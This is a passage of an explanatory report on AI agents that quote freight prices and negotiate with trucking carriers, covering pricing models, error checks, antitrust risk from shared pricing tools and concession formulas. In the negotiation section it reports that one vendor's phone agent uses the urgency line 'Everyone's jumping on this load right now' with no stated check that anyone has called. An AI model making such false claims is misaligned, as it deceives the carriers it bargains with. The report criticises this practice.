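# Autonomous AI agents in freight logistics and pricing: what they decide, how they perform and who is responsible

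## What do freight brokers decide, and what changes when an AI agent decides?

A freight broker arranges transport between a shipper, the business with goods to move, and a carrier, the company that moves them, usually by truck. The broker does not carry the goods itself. It charges the shipper one price, pays the carrier another and keeps the difference. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026), puts the number of brokers in the United States at nearly 28,000 and their share of the country's freight at roughly a third. Most are small, but C.H. Robinson, of Minnesota, handled about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It owns very little transport equipment.

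Employees used to do most of this work by telephone and email. Some brokers now leave part of it to AI agents, software built on a language model that reads messages, uses other systems and takes actions towards a goal. An agent may quote a price, negotiate with a trucking company or book the truck, and on some loads no employee looks at the result before it goes out. How much that matters depends on what the employees were deciding.

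### One load, from request to invoice

Suppose a shipper's warehouse manager emails a broker on Monday to ask the price of moving a full trailer of packaged food 1,120 miles, about the distance from Kansas City to Philadelphia. Pickup is on Thursday. Quoting is awkward because the broker has to name the sell rate (what the shipper will pay) before it knows the buy rate (what a carrier will accept). The broker therefore forecasts the buy rate and adds a profit.

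If the manager likes the price, the shipper tenders the load, meaning it formally offers the job, and the broker accepts or declines. By then the broker should have detailed information about the load. Zipline Logistics' *How a Freight Broker Works*, a broker's guide for its customers, lists handling instructions, compliance standards, the type of trailer and the receiving firm's preferences. Missing details can lead to the wrong price as well as delivery problems, since a refrigerated trailer costs more than a plain one. C.H. Robinson tells its investors that when it accepts an order, it takes on certain responsibilities from origin to destination, and that for most of its services the carrier's contract is with C.H. Robinson, not the customer.

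To find a truck, the broker then calls carriers it has used before or posts the job on a load board, an online listing where carriers look for work. Users post nearly 700,000 loads a day on DAT One, a large board, according to the trade paper Transport Topics. Several carriers may answer, and the broker has to choose one. C.H. Robinson weighs a carrier's service score, available equipment and price. Zipline looks for a clean trailer of the right kind, a valid licence, enough cargo and liability insurance, and a driver with enough legal driving hours left to make the delivery. The choice also carries legal risk, since the Supreme Court ruled in May 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, that federal law does not block state-law claims against brokers for negligent hiring.

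The carrier asks for $2,000, the broker opens at $1,700, and they settle on $1,850. This second price decision sets the buy rate. The broker sends a rate confirmation recording the agreed price, and the load is booked.

At pickup, the broker mostly checks details, first the driver's name, phone number, truck and trailer, and then, once the trailer is full, the pallet count and destination. By signing the bill of lading, the carrier accepts possession of the freight and liability for it. During the trip, the broker tracks the truck by GPS and phone.

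When something goes wrong, new decisions are needed. If the truck breaks down in Indiana, someone has to choose between waiting for a repair and sending a second truck, and ask the receiver for a new delivery time. A closed road may require another route. These choices can add substantial costs that Monday's price did not include.

At delivery, the receiver signs for the goods and notes any shortage or damage. The driver records the arrival time, because the carrier can charge if the wait at the dock is too long. The carrier then sends the broker its invoice and proof of delivery, and the broker bills the shipper.

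### What the broker keeps

The broker sold at $2,100 and bought at $1,850, so its gross margin is $250, or 11.9% of the sell rate. Suppose the cheapest suitable truck on Thursday costs $2,250. The shipper still owes only $2,100, and the broker loses $150. It can ask the shipper for more money or hand the load back, but it will lose goodwill by doing either, and many brokers would take the loss.

Brokers routinely lose money on individual loads. Triumph, a firm that sells payment and data services to the trucking trade, reported a median gross margin of 13%, or $165 a load, in its *Truckload Market Intelligence Report January 2026* (2026). Between 11% and 14% of loads moved at a loss. Large brokers' margins are only a little higher. C.H. Robinson's adjusted gross profit margin in North American surface transport, for example, was 14.6% in the last quarter of 2025.

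The $2,250 price for that truck is also plausible. U.S. Bank's *Spot rates rebound from late 2025 lows as contract pricing remains steady* (2026) reports that the average spot rate rose from $1.65 a mile in November 2025 to $2.01 in February 2026. Over 1,120 miles, those averages come to $1,848 and $2,251. A broker that used November's prices to quote the shipper $2,100 for a February load would have lost about $150 at February's average rate, almost exactly as in the bad version of the example.

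Whether a broker runs that risk depends on how it sells. A spot load, like the one here, is a single shipment priced when it arises. Under contract freight, the shipper and the broker agree a rate in advance for many loads, often for a year. Contract rates move more slowly than spot rates. Over the same three months, U.S. Bank's average contract rate rose only from $2.02 to $2.12. This difference is dangerous for a broker that sells at contract rates but buys at spot rates. C.H. Robinson buys most of its truckload transport on the spot market even when it has sold at a contract rate. Its contracts allow renegotiation and mostly promise no particular volume, but Triumph's *Truckload Market Intelligence Report March 2026* (2026) warns that brokers who suddenly drop commitments risk their reputation. The same report says that sustained inflation usually helps margins on spot freight and hurts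 them on contract freight.

Later events have supported that warning. Abbott (2026) found in *October reports* that spot rates for dry vans, the plain enclosed trailers in the example, reached their highest monthly average since February 2022. In Overdrive's *Brokers making a killing on record-high spot rates?*, an executive at the broker Ease Logistics said that as trucks became more expensive to hire, small brokers with only spot loads might be doing well while larger brokers with contracts suffered. Ease's own margin percentage had stayed fairly flat.

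### Other kinds of freight

The Philadelphia load fills a trailer, but in less-than-truckload (LTL) freight, several shippers' goods share one. The price depends on weight, size and class, a category that reflects how easy the goods are to transport. Brokers have less to negotiate on each shipment than on a full truckload, but they have more details to describe correctly. If a pallet's weight or class is wrong, its price will be wrong even if every calculation is correct.

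A freight forwarder organises international shipments across sea, air, land and customs. According to the logistics firm DocShipper, brokers connect the parties without taking possession of the cargo, while forwarders assume custody and liability. Large firms do both. C.H. Robinson earned $1.05 billion of adjusted gross profit from truckload in 2025 and $610 million from LTL, but also $433 million from ocean freight, where it consolidates shipments, determines their routing and selects the ocean carrier. A forwarder therefore makes more route decisions per shipment than a truck broker and must consult more parties before quoting a price. Quotes are slowest in forwarding, and in October 2026 C.H. Robinson introduced agents for this work too. They cut quoting from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

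### Why brokers want to automate

A broker has to pay for all its telephone calls out of a margin of $165 or $250. FreightWaves' *How are Freight Brokers Staying Afloat?* examines the accounts of a representative mid-sized broker, with about 20 employees and 15,700 loads a year, in the slack market of December 2025. Each load brings in $1,912 and leaves a gross margin of about $189. Payroll takes roughly $150 of that, and software, insurance and other overheads take another $55. Shippers pay after 40 days but carriers want their money after 30, so the broker also borrows to cover the gap, which costs nearly $4 a load. On average, the broker loses about $19 a load.

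An executive at SONAR, the freight-data business of FreightWaves, drew up these accounts for a hypothetical firm. The costs may be too high, because at Triumph's median margin of $165 they would mean that more than half of all loads lose money, which an industry could not sustain for long. The proportions are still useful. Payroll is by far the largest cost the broker controls, and cutting it by a fifth, or $30 a load, would turn the $19 loss into a profit of about $11. FreightWaves estimates that highly automated brokers spend 40% to 50% less per load on dealing with carriers, because their staff handle only the exceptions.

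Slow replies can also lose a broker work, because a shipper with an urgent load may have asked several brokers and given the job to another within an hour. Brokers struggle to staff for the volume of requests. In May 2024, C.H. Robinson estimated that it received more than 11,000 emails a day asking for truckload prices, according to Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Automates Email Responses With AI*.

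### Rules, pricing models and agents

Brokers had automated a good deal before any of this, and "AI" in a press release can mean several different things.

The simplest form of automation is a fixed rule, such as a fuel surcharge. The parties agree on a formula in advance, and the charge follows the price of diesel without anyone reopening the contract. Triumph estimates that each extra dollar per gallon of diesel adds 15 to 20 cents a mile to a carrier's costs. Over 1,120 miles, that is $168 to $224, most of the broker's $250. A fixed rule is easy to inspect but doesn't help in cases its author did not foresee.

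A pricing engine calculates a rate using a statistical model, a set of rules or both. A statistical pricing model estimates the rate from data. Triumph's benchmark, for example, calculates an expected cost from the lane (the origin and destination), trailer type, distance and past shipment prices. It uses six months of history, partly because many lanes have so little traffic that a shorter period would leave gaps. The benchmark is deliberately kept fixed so that it can serve as a yardstick, but a model that sets live prices has to be updated as the market changes. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, when diesel futures rose 14% in a day and brokers had to revise their target rates in hundreds of negotiations already under way.

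Companies were built around such models before language models were useful for the job. Uber Freight, launched in 2017, used machine learning to offer carriers guaranteed upfront prices and to string loads together so that trucks ran empty less often. *How Uber Freight is leveraging AI to make truck routes more efficient* (Villano, 2025) reports its chief executive's claim of a 10% to 15% cut in empty miles. Convoy, based in Seattle, let shippers post loads through a website or their own software and let carriers book them in an app, while it handled pricing, tracking, documents and payment, according to Sacra's *Flexport sells Convoy platform to DAT*. Sacra also reports that investors put in more than $1 billion and valued the company at $3.8 billion at its peak. Convoy shut down in October 2023 after failing to find a buyer. The forwarder Flexport then bought the technology, reportedly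 for $16 million, and relaunched it in February 2024. In July 2025 Flexport sold it to DAT, the load-board company, reportedly for close to $250 million. The companies confirmed neither price, according to FreightWaves' *Less than 2 years after Flexport bought Convoy's tech stack*. Convoy failed as a broker despite its automatic pricing and matching, but other brokers evidently found the software useful.

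The digital brokers needed structured input. A carrier tapped a button in an app, or a shipper's system sent the load as labelled fields. Much of the trade does not work that way. Suppose a warehouse manager writes, "Same as last week, but Philly closes at two now. Any chance of a better price?" A fixed rule can't process this message, and neither can a pricing model, which needs an origin, a destination, a date and a trailer type. An AI agent can look up last week's order, fill in those fields, note the new closing time, request a rate from the pricing engine and reply with a quote of $2,100. If the manager agrees, the agent can enter the order and start looking for a truck.

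An AI agent doesn't have to calculate the price itself, and Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom work for a freight brokerage, argue that it shouldn't. In their design, a pricing model sets a lowest and a highest rate for each load, a fixed formula picks every offer within that range, and the language model only handles the wording. They say that a language model choosing the offers can give different answers in the same situation, which makes its decisions hard to audit. A firm could still let the language model choose the prices, and a carrier couldn't tell from an emailed offer which kind of agent it was dealing with.

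Some freight quotes were already automated before AI agents arrived. C.H. Robinson's pricing engine, for example, sends quotes directly to 44 outside software systems that its customers use. Agents extend this automation to emails and telephone calls, where an employee used to review the request, look at the suggested rate and perhaps notice if it was unreasonable. That employee served as an informal check. A broker can replace it with a formal one by requiring per-decision approval, where a person confirms each quote or booking before it takes effect, or by setting an authority limit, such as a maximum buy rate, beyond which the agent must stop and refer the case to a person. Approving every load uses up much of the time the agent saves, while an authority limit takes less staff time but catches only the errors that exceed it.

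The $2,100 price can now be wrong in two ways. The pricing engine may have predicted that a truck would cost $1,850 when the market rate was $2,250, which is an old problem. Or the agent may have misread the email and obtained a correct price for the wrong job, such as a plain trailer when last week's load was refrigerated. People make that mistake too, but usually one email at a time. An agent that misreads a common phrase will probably misread it in every message that contains it, until somebody checks the invoices.

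## How does an AI agent produce a freight price?

C.H. Robinson's quoting agent, probably the best-documented AI agent that prices freight, relies on a pricing engine rather than its language model to set the price. Mike Neill, the company's chief technology officer, explained in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* that the agent gets the price from the company's Dynamic Pricing Engine and then delivers it to the customer.

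### From email to quote

Suppose the warehouse manager sends the email about the Philadelphia load to C.H. Robinson. The language model first has to recognise it as a price request, since customers also email to tender loads, arrange pickups and ask where their freight is. It then has to identify the type of transport. According to C.H. Robinson (2024), the model could distinguish between truckload, LTL, air and intermodal (truck and rail) requests at launch.

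Next, the model extracts the origin, destination, dates, equipment and weight, though emails often omit some of these. Mark Albrecht, C.H. Robinson's vice president for AI, gave the example of a shipper who writes only "I have a load for Tuesday" and expects the broker to know the rest. C.H. Robinson (2024) says the software connects details from different parts of the email, works out what is missing and fills the gaps. To make this possible, the company built a knowledge base of each customer's requirements, many of which employees had previously kept in their heads, according to *C.H. Robinson overcomes decades-old barriers to automate the logistics industry* (2024), a case study by Microsoft, which supplies the underlying AI services.

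The agent then sends the completed request to the pricing engine. The price it returns depends partly on the market and partly on instructions that employees have already given. In C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI*, a set of slides from May 2026, the customer's account team sets a pricing strategy in advance but does not choose each price. The agent emails the quote automatically, and the team gives feedback afterwards.

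Another AI tool then adjusts the policy. Damon Lee, the chief financial officer, explained in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* that the company might set a pricing strategy at 8 a.m. and start testing it by 8:05. If the strategy isn't producing the expected volume and margin, the tool changes it two minutes later. Strategies that used to stand for 30 or even 90 days now change hundreds of times a day. The engine therefore calculates the price from targets that people set and other software keeps adjusting.

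### Growth since 2024

When C.H. Robinson announced the agent on May 7, 2024, it was answering 2,000 price requests a day in an average of 2 minutes 13 seconds and had served 2,268 truckload customers. By October 31, it was sending 2,600 quotes a day, at 32 seconds each, and had begun quoting less-than-truckload (LTL) shipments, although Supply Chain Dive did not report this as a new capability until April 2025. That month, C.H. Robinson (2025) said LTL quotes had grown by at least 30% every month since their introduction. Five months of 30% growth would multiply the volume by 3.7, but the company did not give a starting number.

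The speed has barely changed since. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported 32 seconds in March, and in June the chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said 31 in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). Accounts differ on how long employees took. Lee said 17 to 20 minutes, while an account manager in Microsoft's case study said "hours". The number of quotes has kept growing, from well over half a million by November 2024 to well over a million by April 2025 and more than 1.5 million later that year.

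These totals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent now answers 100% of requests. Lee put the requests to the North American surface business at about 600,000 a year, of which employees used to answer 60% to 65%. But the agent's total seems to have grown by about half a million in the five months to April 2025. The 11,000 pricing emails a day that the company counted in 2024 would come to about 2.75 million over 250 working days, although some of those came from carriers. Perhaps Lee was counting only one kind of request. None of these figures, nor the 32 seconds the agent takes to quote, measures whether its prices are accurate.

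By October 26, 2026, C.H. Robinson's newer agents for ocean and air freight had produced more than 80,000 quotes for more than 3,600 customers, according to Indian Transport & Logistics' *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026). A quote takes two to three minutes, down from a day for air and two to three days for ocean.

For a shipment from Shanghai, the agent must first determine which of two ports the shipper means. Salivio (2026) reports in *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* that one port requires a longer haul and a toll, and that the 43 terminals charge different fees. If the shipper names no port, the software can suggest one based on the pickup point, the frequency of sailings and the inland transport available. A separate agent checks the terminals' websites every day and monitors emails for fee notices. The language model affects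 the price more directly here than in trucking, because a misread fee notice could affect every quote through that terminal.

### Calculating a spot price

C.H. Robinson does not publish its formula. In C.H. Robinson's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing for investors, it mentions separate "costing" and pricing models, which work on what it pays for trucks and what it charges customers. For any broker, the difficulty in choosing a margin is that a higher price makes the shipper less likely to accept. If *p* is the sell rate, *c* is the forecast buy rate and *W(p)* is the probability of winning the load at that price, then:

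expected profit = *W(p)* × (*p* − *c*)

For the Philadelphia load, the forecast buy rate was $1,850. The probabilities below are invented, but they have the right shape.

| Sell rate | Gross margin if the broker wins | Chance of winning | Expected profit per quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | $100 | 60% | $60 |
| $2,100 | $250 | 40% | $100 |
| $2,250 | $400 | 15% | $60 |

Of these prices, $2,100 has the highest expected profit, even though the broker will lose the load more often than not. A broker that needed volume might still quote $1,950, giving up $40 of expected profit per quote to win 50% more loads. Lee described this trade-off, saying that the company can favour margin when plenty of loads are coming in and price more aggressively when there are fewer.

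The winning probabilities are hard to estimate. A broker can learn from its past quotes, including the ones it lost. C.H. Robinson's executives say their company does this, according to MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Touts “Lean AI” Gains as Freight Demand Stays Muted*, an automatically generated summary of an investor conference. But when a quote loses, the broker may learn only that the shipper turned it down, not what a rival charged or whether the shipment went ahead.

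A cost forecast can also be right on average and still reduce the broker's profit. Suppose a truck costs $1,850, but the engine's forecast is $150 too low half the time and $150 too high the other half. If the broker always adds $250, it will quote either $1,950 or $2,250, and in both cases its expected profit is $60 instead of $100. Because shippers accept the low quotes four times as often as the high ones, 80% of the loads this broker wins are underpriced, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

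### Where errors enter

An error can occur at any step between the email and the reply. Any broker could use the checks in this table, though C.H. Robinson has publicly described only some of them.

| Step | Possible error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the email | The agent treats a truckload request as LTL | Compare the weight and pallet count with the type of transport |
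| Extract the details | 42,000 pounds becomes 4,200 | Set plausible limits, and repeat the details in the quote for the shipper to see |
| Fill the gaps | The agent assumes a plain trailer when the goods need refrigeration | Compare with past orders, and ask about any gap that would change the price |
| Find the freight class (LTL) | The class is missing, out of date or wrong | Look up the commodity and recalculate from weight and dimensions |
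| Apply the customer's rules | The agent uses another customer's discount or an expired surcharge | Match the sender to the account, and give every rule an end date |
| Calculate the rate | The forecast rests on last month's market | Compare with what carriers are charging today |
| Send the quote | The shipper accepts after the market has moved | Give the quote an expiry time |

A missing zero that turns 42,000 pounds into 4,200 could also change the type of transport, because a 4,200-pound load looks like less-than-truckload (LTL) freight. The pricing engine would then calculate a price correctly from the wrong weight and transport type.

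LTL quotes are especially vulnerable to missing or incorrect information. Many shippers do not know their freight's class, so they may leave it out of emailed orders or get it wrong, according to Greg West, C.H. Robinson's vice president for LTL (C.H. Robinson, 2025). The carrier may then hold the goods for inspection, issue a new invoice and charge more.

The price also depends on the shipper's measurements. A pallet 48 inches long, 40 wide and 48 high takes up 53.3 cubic feet, so at 600 pounds its density is about 11.3 pounds per cubic foot. If the shipper forgets some packaging and gives the height as 40 inches, the density appears to be 13.5. Denser freight generally falls into a cheaper class, so the agent can read the shipper's email correctly and still quote too little, and nobody may notice until the carrier measures the pallet.

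C.H. Robinson introduced an agent for classifying LTL freight in 2025, shortly before an overhaul of the national classification system that July. The agent determined the class and code for about 2,000 orders a day, taking about 10 seconds for a type of freight it hadn't seen before and three seconds for one on which the company's experts had trained it. Albrecht told Transport Topics, in *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*, that the newer agents can search a database of commodity classes and check their own work. This should catch lookup errors, but it won't catch a wrong weight, because the agent would check its answer against the same weight. The company also says the classifier helps with orders, which come after quotes, so some wrong classes may be discovered only after the shipper has accepted a price.

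Stale market data is harder to spot because each quote looks reasonable by itself. In the earlier case, a truck costs $2,250 but the engine still forecasts $1,850. Rivals with fresher data are quoting around $2,500, so the shipper accepts the engine's $2,100 quote much more often, perhaps 80% of the time. The broker goes from an expected profit of $100 a quote to an expected loss of $120.

A sudden run of wins is therefore a warning sign, and a tool that monitors volume every few minutes, like the one Lee described, might detect it and raise the margin. The tool will be slower to detect the loss itself, because a broker who quotes on Monday may not hire the truck until Thursday. Until then, any check on whether the strategy is earning the expected margin has to rely on the mistaken cost forecast.

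### One faulty rule, thousands of quotes

A small error becomes expensive when an agent repeats it all day. If a faulty customer rule left a $200 refrigeration charge out of 5% of quotes, the agent would send 130 wrong quotes a day at its October 2024 rate of 2,600 quotes a day. If shippers accepted half of them, the broker would lose $13,000 a day until somebody noticed the thin margins on those loads.

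A broker would do better to read the first few dozen quotes after every change to a rule than to rely on a random daily sample. If staff read 50 random quotes a day and always recognise this error when they see it, they have a 92% chance of finding it on the first day. For a faulty rule that affects only 0.5% of quotes, or 13 a day, the daily chance is 22%, and it takes ten days to reach 92%. About 130 wrong quotes have gone out by then in both cases, because the rarer fault takes longer to find but affects fewer quotes each day.

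Automation makes the fault easier to repair. Once staff find it, they can correct it in one place and search for every quote it affected. That would be much harder if a dozen employees had each forgotten the charge occasionally. Whether shippers can hold the broker to quotes already sent is a separate legal question.

### When rivals use the same pricing tool

If several brokers buy the same pricing engine, a fault in it will affect all of them. Competition lawyers worry more that an engine that works well could reduce price competition between those brokers.

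In the earlier example, a broker that raised its price from $2,100 to $2,250 cut its chance of winning from 40% to 15%. But if its rivals' quotes all rose by $150 at the same time, the shipper would have no cheaper option, and the chance might stay near 40%. At 40%, the broker's expected profit at $2,250 would be $160 instead of $60. This could happen without the brokers speaking to each other, if they all followed a shared tool that recommended higher prices. The same tool could also hurt carriers by recommending lower buy rates to brokers that ought to be competing for trucks.

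The US Department of Justice made a similar allegation against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, the department alleged that property managers each gave RealPage confidential data with the understanding that it would influence the recommendations to their competitors. Bloomberg Government's *RealPage Antitrust Suit Shows Importance of Vetting AI Tools* warns that a firm could be implicated just by supplying sensitive prices and taking the recommendation, even if it never talks to the other users. The department also sued Agri Stats, which compiles benchmarks for the meat industry. RealPage settled in November 2025 and Agri Stats in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026).

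Brokers reasonably reply that pooled rate data is useful and often lawful. A small broker may handle only a few loads a year on a quiet lane, so its forecasts would be worse without a benchmark such as Triumph's. In the example above, a $150 forecasting error cost $40 a quote. C.H. Robinson has so many shipments of its own that it needs other firms' data much less, so a ban on pooling would probably help the largest brokers most.

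The recent settlements don't amount to such a ban. According to the Reuters article, the risk depends on what information firms share and how they use it. *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, 2026) finds that enforcers are most concerned about detailed, nonpublic and strategically valuable data. Brokers face a further difficulty because the agencies have withdrawn their old "safety zone" guidance and now judge each case separately. A monthly average of past rates on a busy lane is probably fine, but a tool that collects brokers' live quotes and recommends a price is much riskier.

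California's *AB 325*, in force since January 1, 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. An algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitor data to set prices or commercial terms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Alston & Bird (2025) note that competitor data includes public data.

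Using a common algorithm is not illegal in itself. This part of the law still requires an unlawful agreement, and Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith's *AB 325 and SB 763* describes the result as the "same prohibited conduct" with a lower pleading standard. A plaintiff now has to make an agreement plausible, but need not plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. This standard applies to every conspiracy claim under California's antitrust statute, whether or not it involves an algorithm. It is still unclear whether federal courts will follow it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

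The law also makes it illegal to coerce others into adopting a common algorithm's prices. A software supplier that penalised brokers for overriding its rates would be an obvious target. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million.

C.H. Robinson's own engine probably falls outside the definition, as long as no other firm uses it to set prices. An engine that a supplier sells to fifty brokers and trains on their combined transactions would probably fall inside it. Its users' liability would then depend on whether there was any agreement or coercion.

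So far, no case of this kind appears to concern freight. In *The Growing Antitrust Risk for Pricing Software Firms*, the consultancy Capstone expects more lawsuits and names construction and healthcare among the industries at risk. A freight broker sued in California would also have a defence that a landlord lacks. A 1994 federal law largely prevents states from regulating the economics of trucking and freight brokerage, according to C.H. Robinson's annual filing. The broker would surely argue that this law blocks a state claim about its prices, and the Supreme Court's May 2026 ruling on negligent hiring doesn't settle the point. Federal antitrust law would apply either way.

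## How do AI agents bargain with trucking companies?

After the shipper accepts $2,100 for the Philadelphia load, the broker has to hire a truck for less. In the earlier example, an employee did this by telephone, countering the carrier's $2,000 with $1,700 and settling at $1,850. AI agents now take some of these calls. Some agents only collect the carrier's price and pass the call to an employee, while others bargain or even book the truck.

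### An automated carrier call

Parade, a San Francisco company, sells such an agent to brokers. According to its *CoDriver Voice* manual, the carrier calls the number on a posted load and the agent asks for the carrier's MC number, which identifies a trucking company to the federal regulator. The agent looks the number up in the broker's compliance software. If the broker has marked the carrier "No Dispatch", the agent tells the caller so and hangs up. Otherwise it finds the load by origin and destination, gives the details and asks for a price.

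The next step depends on numbers the broker set in advance. The "Book Now" rate is the price at which the broker is ready to book, and the agent can quote it to the carrier. The maximum rate is the most the broker will pay. The agent transfers a carrier to an employee if the carrier's asking price is at most 30% or $250 above the Book Now rate, whichever is lower. With a Book Now rate of $1,800 on the Philadelphia load, the limit is $2,050, so the agent transfers the carrier who wants $2,000. It also transfers callers who ask for a person and callers whose company or load it can't identify.

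That version recorded prices but did not negotiate them. Parade's *Codriver Voice Negotiation* (2025) announced that the phone agent could now negotiate when a carrier quotes above the Book Now rate. It can point out how small the difference is, create urgency, mention other carriers' offers, ask for the carrier's best price or make a counter-offer.

Parade's *CoDriver Negotiation*, the manual for the email version, gives the rules in more detail. The agent checks which tactics fit the quote and picks one at random. To make a counter-offer, it adds a small random amount to the Book Now rate without exceeding the maximum. It avoids prices ending in 0 or 5 so that the number looks less mechanical. In the manual's example, a Book Now rate of $1,600 and a maximum of $1,650 produce an offer of $1,647. The agent tries this once per carrier per load, and not at all in the last two hours before pickup.

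These simple rules handle some cases badly. The published conditions allow the counter-offer whenever the carrier's quote is less than $50 above the Book Now rate, so a carrier asking $1,630 could in principle be offered $1,647, more than it asked for, though the software presumably prevents this. A quote between $50 and $80 above the Book Now rate fits none of the listed tactics. A manager can find such problems by reading the rules, which is much harder when a language model decides what to offer.

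HappyRobot, another supplier, has built a demonstration agent that goes as far as booking a load. The agent checks the carrier's authority with the federal regulator, then sends a one-time code and won't discuss loads until the caller has read it back. The two sides have at most three rounds to agree a price. If they agree, the agent books the load and transfers the carrier to a senior employee, though the demonstration only simulates this transfer.

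Amazon also negotiates with carriers by chat. Carriers with strong performance scores can propose a rate and a pickup time to Amazon Relay's assistant, which can approve the proposal or make a counteroffer. If the assistant approves, the carrier can book immediately.

Brokers that buy these products don't have to use every function. Parade's *A Staged Approach to Voice AI* (2025) suggests starting with identity and compliance checks, which by Parade's own figures filter out 15% to 40% of callers, then adding load details and finally negotiation. Even in the last stage, the agent only starts the bargaining, and an employee then tries to lower the price further. Parade calls the two reductions "additive", but they may not be if carriers learn to save some of their concessions for the employee. MODE Global, a large Dallas broker, began with an agent that answers calls, presents loads and starts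 the vetting. Its supplier, HappyRobot, reports promising early negotiations there but gives no figures. At Circle Logistics, the agents also negotiate rates and confirm bookings, according to Becker in *Circle Logistics x HappyRobot*.

### Who chooses the number?

The important difference between these agents is whether the language model chooses the price or only puts it into words.

In the first design, the broker gives the model a target and a maximum, tells it to pay as little as possible and lets it decide each offer. Unlike a formula that only counts bargaining rounds, the model can use what the carrier tells it. For example, a driver who mentions that he is empty in Kansas City and wants to be home in Pennsylvania by the weekend will probably take less than $2,000.

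Language models may not make good use of what they know about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents bargain over several terms at once and gave some of them information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood the information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. If freight agents behave the same way, a carrier could get a better price by opening at $2,200 instead of $2,000.

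In the second design, the language model extracts a number from the carrier's message and passes it to ordinary software, which decides whether to accept and what to offer next. The model then writes the reply. In HappyRobot's demonstration, the maximum rate stays in a separate program, and the model is told only whether to accept, counter or reject. The developers found that the booking system would accept a load priced above the maximum, so only the separate program protects the broker's margin.

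HappyRobot's *The Agentic and Deterministic Hybrid Enterprises Need* makes a general argument for this split that also promotes the company's product. It says a discount or payment plan has to follow the firm's rules exactly, however flexible the conversation. Researchers with nothing to sell to brokers have used the same split. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents run an online business, includes simulated suppliers whose prices and concessions all come from fixed code. A language model turns each decision into a chat message and must relay the exact price. This design is meant to give every agent the same supplier economics, which a supplier played entirely by a language model could not guarantee.

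An AI agent can still make false statements to carriers when its price is fixed. One of Parade's sample phrases for its phone agent is "Everyone's jumping on this load right now", and the announcement mentions no requirement that anyone has called. The email version uses a similar tactic, but mentions competing offers only after the load has received at least three quotes. A broker that cares about its reputation with carriers needs rules like this for what its agent says, as well as for the prices it offers.

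The designs can also become harder to tell apart as products change. Parade's negotiator originally required a Book Now rate, but Parade's *CoDriver Voice 2.0* advertises negotiation "even without preset target rates". The agent could still ask for the carrier's best price without a target rate. If it makes counter-offers, a broker should ask what the amounts are based on.

### A formula for making concessions

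Nguyen and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and the brokerage group Transportation Insight/NTG, published an unusually complete version of the second design in April 2026. Their agent works with three rates for each load:

- The floor is the lowest rate the pricing model considers, and the agent's offers start just above it.
- The target is the rate towards which the agent raises its offers. The pricing model can change it during the conversation.
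- The ceiling is the most the broker will pay under any circumstances.

The two sides have *T* rounds to agree, ten in the paper. In round *t*, the agent offers:

offer = floor + (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*) × (target − floor)

The exponent *β* controls when the agent raises its offers. If *β* is 1, the offers rise in equal steps. If *β* is greater than 1, most of the increase comes early, which negotiation researchers call a Conceder strategy. If *β* is less than 1, most of it comes late, which they call a Boulware strategy.

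This curve comes from a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, who left *β* for the system's designer to choose. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it for each load:

*β* = *c*/(100*s*)

Here *s* is the gap between floor and target, divided by the floor, and *c* is a constant that the broker sets. At *c* = 3, the agent concedes in equal steps if the gap is 3% of the floor, concedes early if it is smaller and holds out if it is larger. With a floor of $1,800, the offers are as follows.

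| Target | Gap | *β* | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,818 | 1% | 3.0 | $1,808.35 | $1,814.29 | $1,816.71 | $1,818 |
| $1,854 | 3% | 1.0 | $1,805.40 | $1,827.00 | $1,843.20 | $1,854 |
| $1,935 | 7.5% | 0.4 | $1,800.43 | $1,823.86 | $1,877.28 | $1,935 |

This makes sense because an $18 gap between floor and target is too small to risk losing a truck over, while a $135 gap can justify longer haggling. But a wide gap could also mean that the pricing model has little data on the lane, in which case its floor may be far below what any carrier would accept. An agent that holds out near such a floor is likely to lose trucks.

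The agent accepts a carrier's price if it is no higher than the offer the agent was about to make. Its new offers never exceed the target, so it normally won't pay more than the target. With a target of $1,818 and a ceiling of $1,836, it will turn down $1,825 even in the last round. The ceiling affects the offers only when the pricing model supplies no target, in which case the agent uses the ceiling as the target.

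### When the target moves during a call

Calculating *β* from the gap causes a problem when the pricing model revises the target during a call. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the target $1,818, and the agent has just made its first offer of $1,808.35 when the target jumps to $1,935, perhaps because diesel has become more expensive. That would be a large change for the middle of a phone call, but it makes the problem easy to see.

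The gap is now 7.5%, so *β* falls from 3 to 0.4 and the agent switches from conceding early to holding out. In round 2, the plain formula puts the offer (2/10)^2.5 × $135, or $2.41, above the floor. The agent would cut its offer from $1,808.35 to $1,802.41 just after learning that trucks had become more expensive, which the carrier would reasonably take as bad faith.

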